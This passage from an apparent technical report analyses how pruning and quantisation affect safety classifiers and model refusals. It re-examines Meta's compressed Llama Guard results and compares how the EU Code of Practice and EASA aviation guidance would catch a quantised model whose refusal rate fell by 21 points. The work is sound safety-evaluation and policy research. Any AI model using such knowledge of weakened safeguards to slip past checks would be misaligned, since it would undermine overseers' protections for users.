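| Cutting the output layer | 128,000 possible tokens to 20 | 0.4 GB |

(The original has 1.2 billion weights, but the phone software has to store one large table twice, which brings the total to 1.5 billion.)

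To choose which layers to remove, the team measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. A layer that changes its input very little has a similarity close to 1 and is a good candidate for removal. One sentence in the paper reverses this, probably by mistake. Within the MLP blocks, the team ranked neurons by their average squared activity over a few thousand batches of text.

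The classifier only needs to write "safe", "unsafe", a category number and a few symbols, so in the last step the team deleted the connections to every other token. This removed about 263 million weights without affecting the scores of the tokens the classifier uses. The finished model has about 860 million weights, although the paper's results table gives 1.1 billion, the count before this step. Having fewer weights accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the sevenfold reduction in size, and rounding for a factor of about 4.

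The team did the safety training during and after compression. They trained the model on labelled conversations while simulating the rounding of its main layers, and used the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 as the teacher model. On an ordinary Android phone, the compressed model starts generating text within 2.5 seconds and produces at least 30 tokens a second.

### Missed content and false alarms

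Meta tested the compressed classifier itself, comparing it with Llama Guard 3-1B, an uncompressed classifier that also began as the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. Neither classifier was made from the other, so this is not quite a test of one model before and after compression.

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss harmful content, which then reaches someone, or it can raise a false alarm and block something harmless. The paper reports the false alarm rate and a combined score called F1:

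$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{caught}}{2\times\text{caught}+\text{missed}+\text{false alarms}}.$$

It does not report the miss rate. Anyone who knew the proportion of unsafe items in the test could work it out. If half were unsafe, then with $f$ as the false alarm rate,

$$\text{miss rate}=1-\frac{F_1(1+f)}{2-F_1}.$$

The last column below uses that assumption, so its values are only illustrative. Each cell shows the uncompressed sibling first and the compressed model second.

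| Language | F1 | False alarms | Misses, if half the items are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899, 0.904 | 9.0%, 8.4% | 11%, 11% |
| French | 0.939, 0.873 | 1.2%, 7.2% | 10%, 17% |
| German | 0.851, 0.847 | 6.0%, 13.5% | 21%, 17% |
| Italian | 0.897, 0.897 | 11.1%, 11.1% | 10%, 10% |
| Spanish | 0.840, 0.855 | 8.4%, 8.4% | 22%, 19% |
| Portuguese | 0.798, 0.844 | 10.8%, 11.2% | 26%, 19% |
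| Hindi | 0.815, 0.782 | 8.8%, 10.4% | 25%, 29% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819, 0.825 | 9.9%, 13.0% | 24%, 21% |
| Indonesian | 0.875, 0.833 | 8.3%, 12.1% | 16%, 20% |

Fedorov and colleagues claim that the compressed model has better F1 scores and false alarm rates in English and in five of the eight other languages. Their figures support this only for English. F1 is at least as high in four of the other languages, or five if the small drop in German counts as a tie. The false alarm rate improves in none of the eight and rises in six.

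The German results show why false alarms and misses need separate figures. The F1 score barely changes, but the compressed model raises more than twice as many false alarms and, on the half-and-half assumption, misses less unsafe content, apparently because it labels more content unsafe. In French, it makes more of both errors. The operator of a children's service might accept the change in German, but no operator would want the one in French.

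F1 also depends on how common harmful content is. Suppose a German service handles 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the table, the sibling would miss about 21 harmful messages and block 594 harmless ones. The compressed model would miss about 17 and block about 1,337. Their F1 scores on this traffic would be about 0.20 and 0.11, although their scores on the test were almost equal.

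Even the improvement in English may not come from compression. Distillation raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning, which is more than the compressed model's 0.5-point lead in English. The paper lists distillation among its compression steps, so the uncompressed sibling was probably trained without it. As in the image classifier experiments, better training may have hidden a small loss from pruning and rounding. The group advises developers to use the 8-billion-weight classifier when they can. Its false alarm rate in English was 4.0%.

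### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe, large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic.

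That chapter matters mainly for compressed versions of very large models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the chapter's drafters expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies. Training a model with 1.2 billion weights on 9 trillion tokens takes about $6.5\times10^{22}$ operations by the usual estimate, roughly 1/150 of that threshold, not counting the computation used to train its parent and teachers.

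A company can do less testing on a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
2. The company has enough information about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
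3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model's scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
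3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. If the new model qualifies, it needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

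Under these conditions, the reference model need not be the new model's parent, and could be a separately trained small model if the company knew enough about it. It also need not have gone through the full assessment, because a model can meet the first condition by having been released early enough.

Most compressed models would easily meet the benchmark condition, because compression seldom makes a model more capable. The condition is a sensible test for some risks. For example, a model that knows less chemistry is less useful to someone who wants to make a weapon, even if it refuses less often. The test is misleading when a model refuses less often but is no less capable, as happened with several of the quantised models in Kadadekar's audit.

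The third condition could cover such a case, but much depends on how "known" is read, because a company that has not tested a compressed model's refusals knows of no difference. One could argue that published results already make a loss foreseeable, and the required safety margin supports that reading. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute copy also helps, because it defines "model" in comparisons between models as a single version. A company therefore cannot treat a 4-bit copy and its 16-bit parent as one model and has to show that they are similar.

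### Aviation guidance

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that a company seeking approval should record every optimisation "that may affect the model behaviour", such as pruning or quantisation, and evaluate its effect. This objective applies only to changes made after training. Rounding simulated during training, as in Llama Guard, would come under the ordinary objectives for training and testing.

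EASA requires the company to return to the learning stage and verify the model there if an optimisation changes its behaviour or performance. When engineers later convert the model for the aircraft's hardware, EASA accepts only optimisations that keep its behaviour unchanged within tolerances set in advance. Its examples of acceptable late changes include a switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which is a form of quantisation, so whether quantisation requires a return to the learning stage depends largely on the tolerances. A limit on each output would catch answers that change in opposite directions, which a limit on the average difference would miss.

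The company then tests the converted model itself. It should:

- verify that no conversion or optimisation has adversely altered the properties it set out to preserve;
- run the test data again and explain any difference from the trained model's results;
- check that the outputs stay stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, and that the model copes with adverse conditions such as snow and fog;
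- test it against its requirements on the target hardware, and again with the surrounding systems connected.

If the company moves the model to a different chip, it can keep much of its evidence about data and training but has to repeat these tests. The requirement to test in adverse conditions fits the results of Liebenwein and colleagues, whose networks tolerated less pruning when tested on altered images than on ordinary ones.

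EASA does keep some of the older view of size. Its guidance on choosing a model notes that simpler models "may generalise better", and it cites the 2018 work on compression as a way to obtain stronger generalisation bounds. But it also concedes that bounds for large neural networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data, and it points to bounds from a separate test set as an alternative. For a fixed model and $n$ fresh, independent test examples, the reasoning behind the Occam bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

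$$\text{true error}\le\text{test error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the added error is 0.012, however many weights the model has. The guarantee covers only the model that was tested, so a result for the parent does not carry over to its pruned copy. A company would need about three million test cases without a mistake to show, at the same confidence, that a model errs less than once in a million cases.

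This guidance is not yet binding law. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation under the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency gave three months for comments and planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA published a new version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes this version as extending the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still lists it as a proposal.

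### What each approach would catch

In Kadadekar's audit, rounding the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model with GPTQ left its main quality score unchanged but lowered its refusal rate by 21 points. The model is far too small to fall under the EU chapter and is unsuitable for use in an aircraft, but it shows how the two sets of conditions differ.

The copy would probably meet the Code's benchmark condition. Whether it met the third condition would depend on whether someone had compared its refusals with the parent's, or had thought a loss of refusals likely enough to check for one. Testing a small model of the same size could not replace that comparison, because models of equal size can differ widely in how often they refuse.

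EASA's approach would require the company to test the copy against a list of properties the company had drawn up beforehand. The tests would reveal the fall in refusal rate if the list included that rate. If the list covered only accuracy and speed, the copy could pass every test despite the fall.
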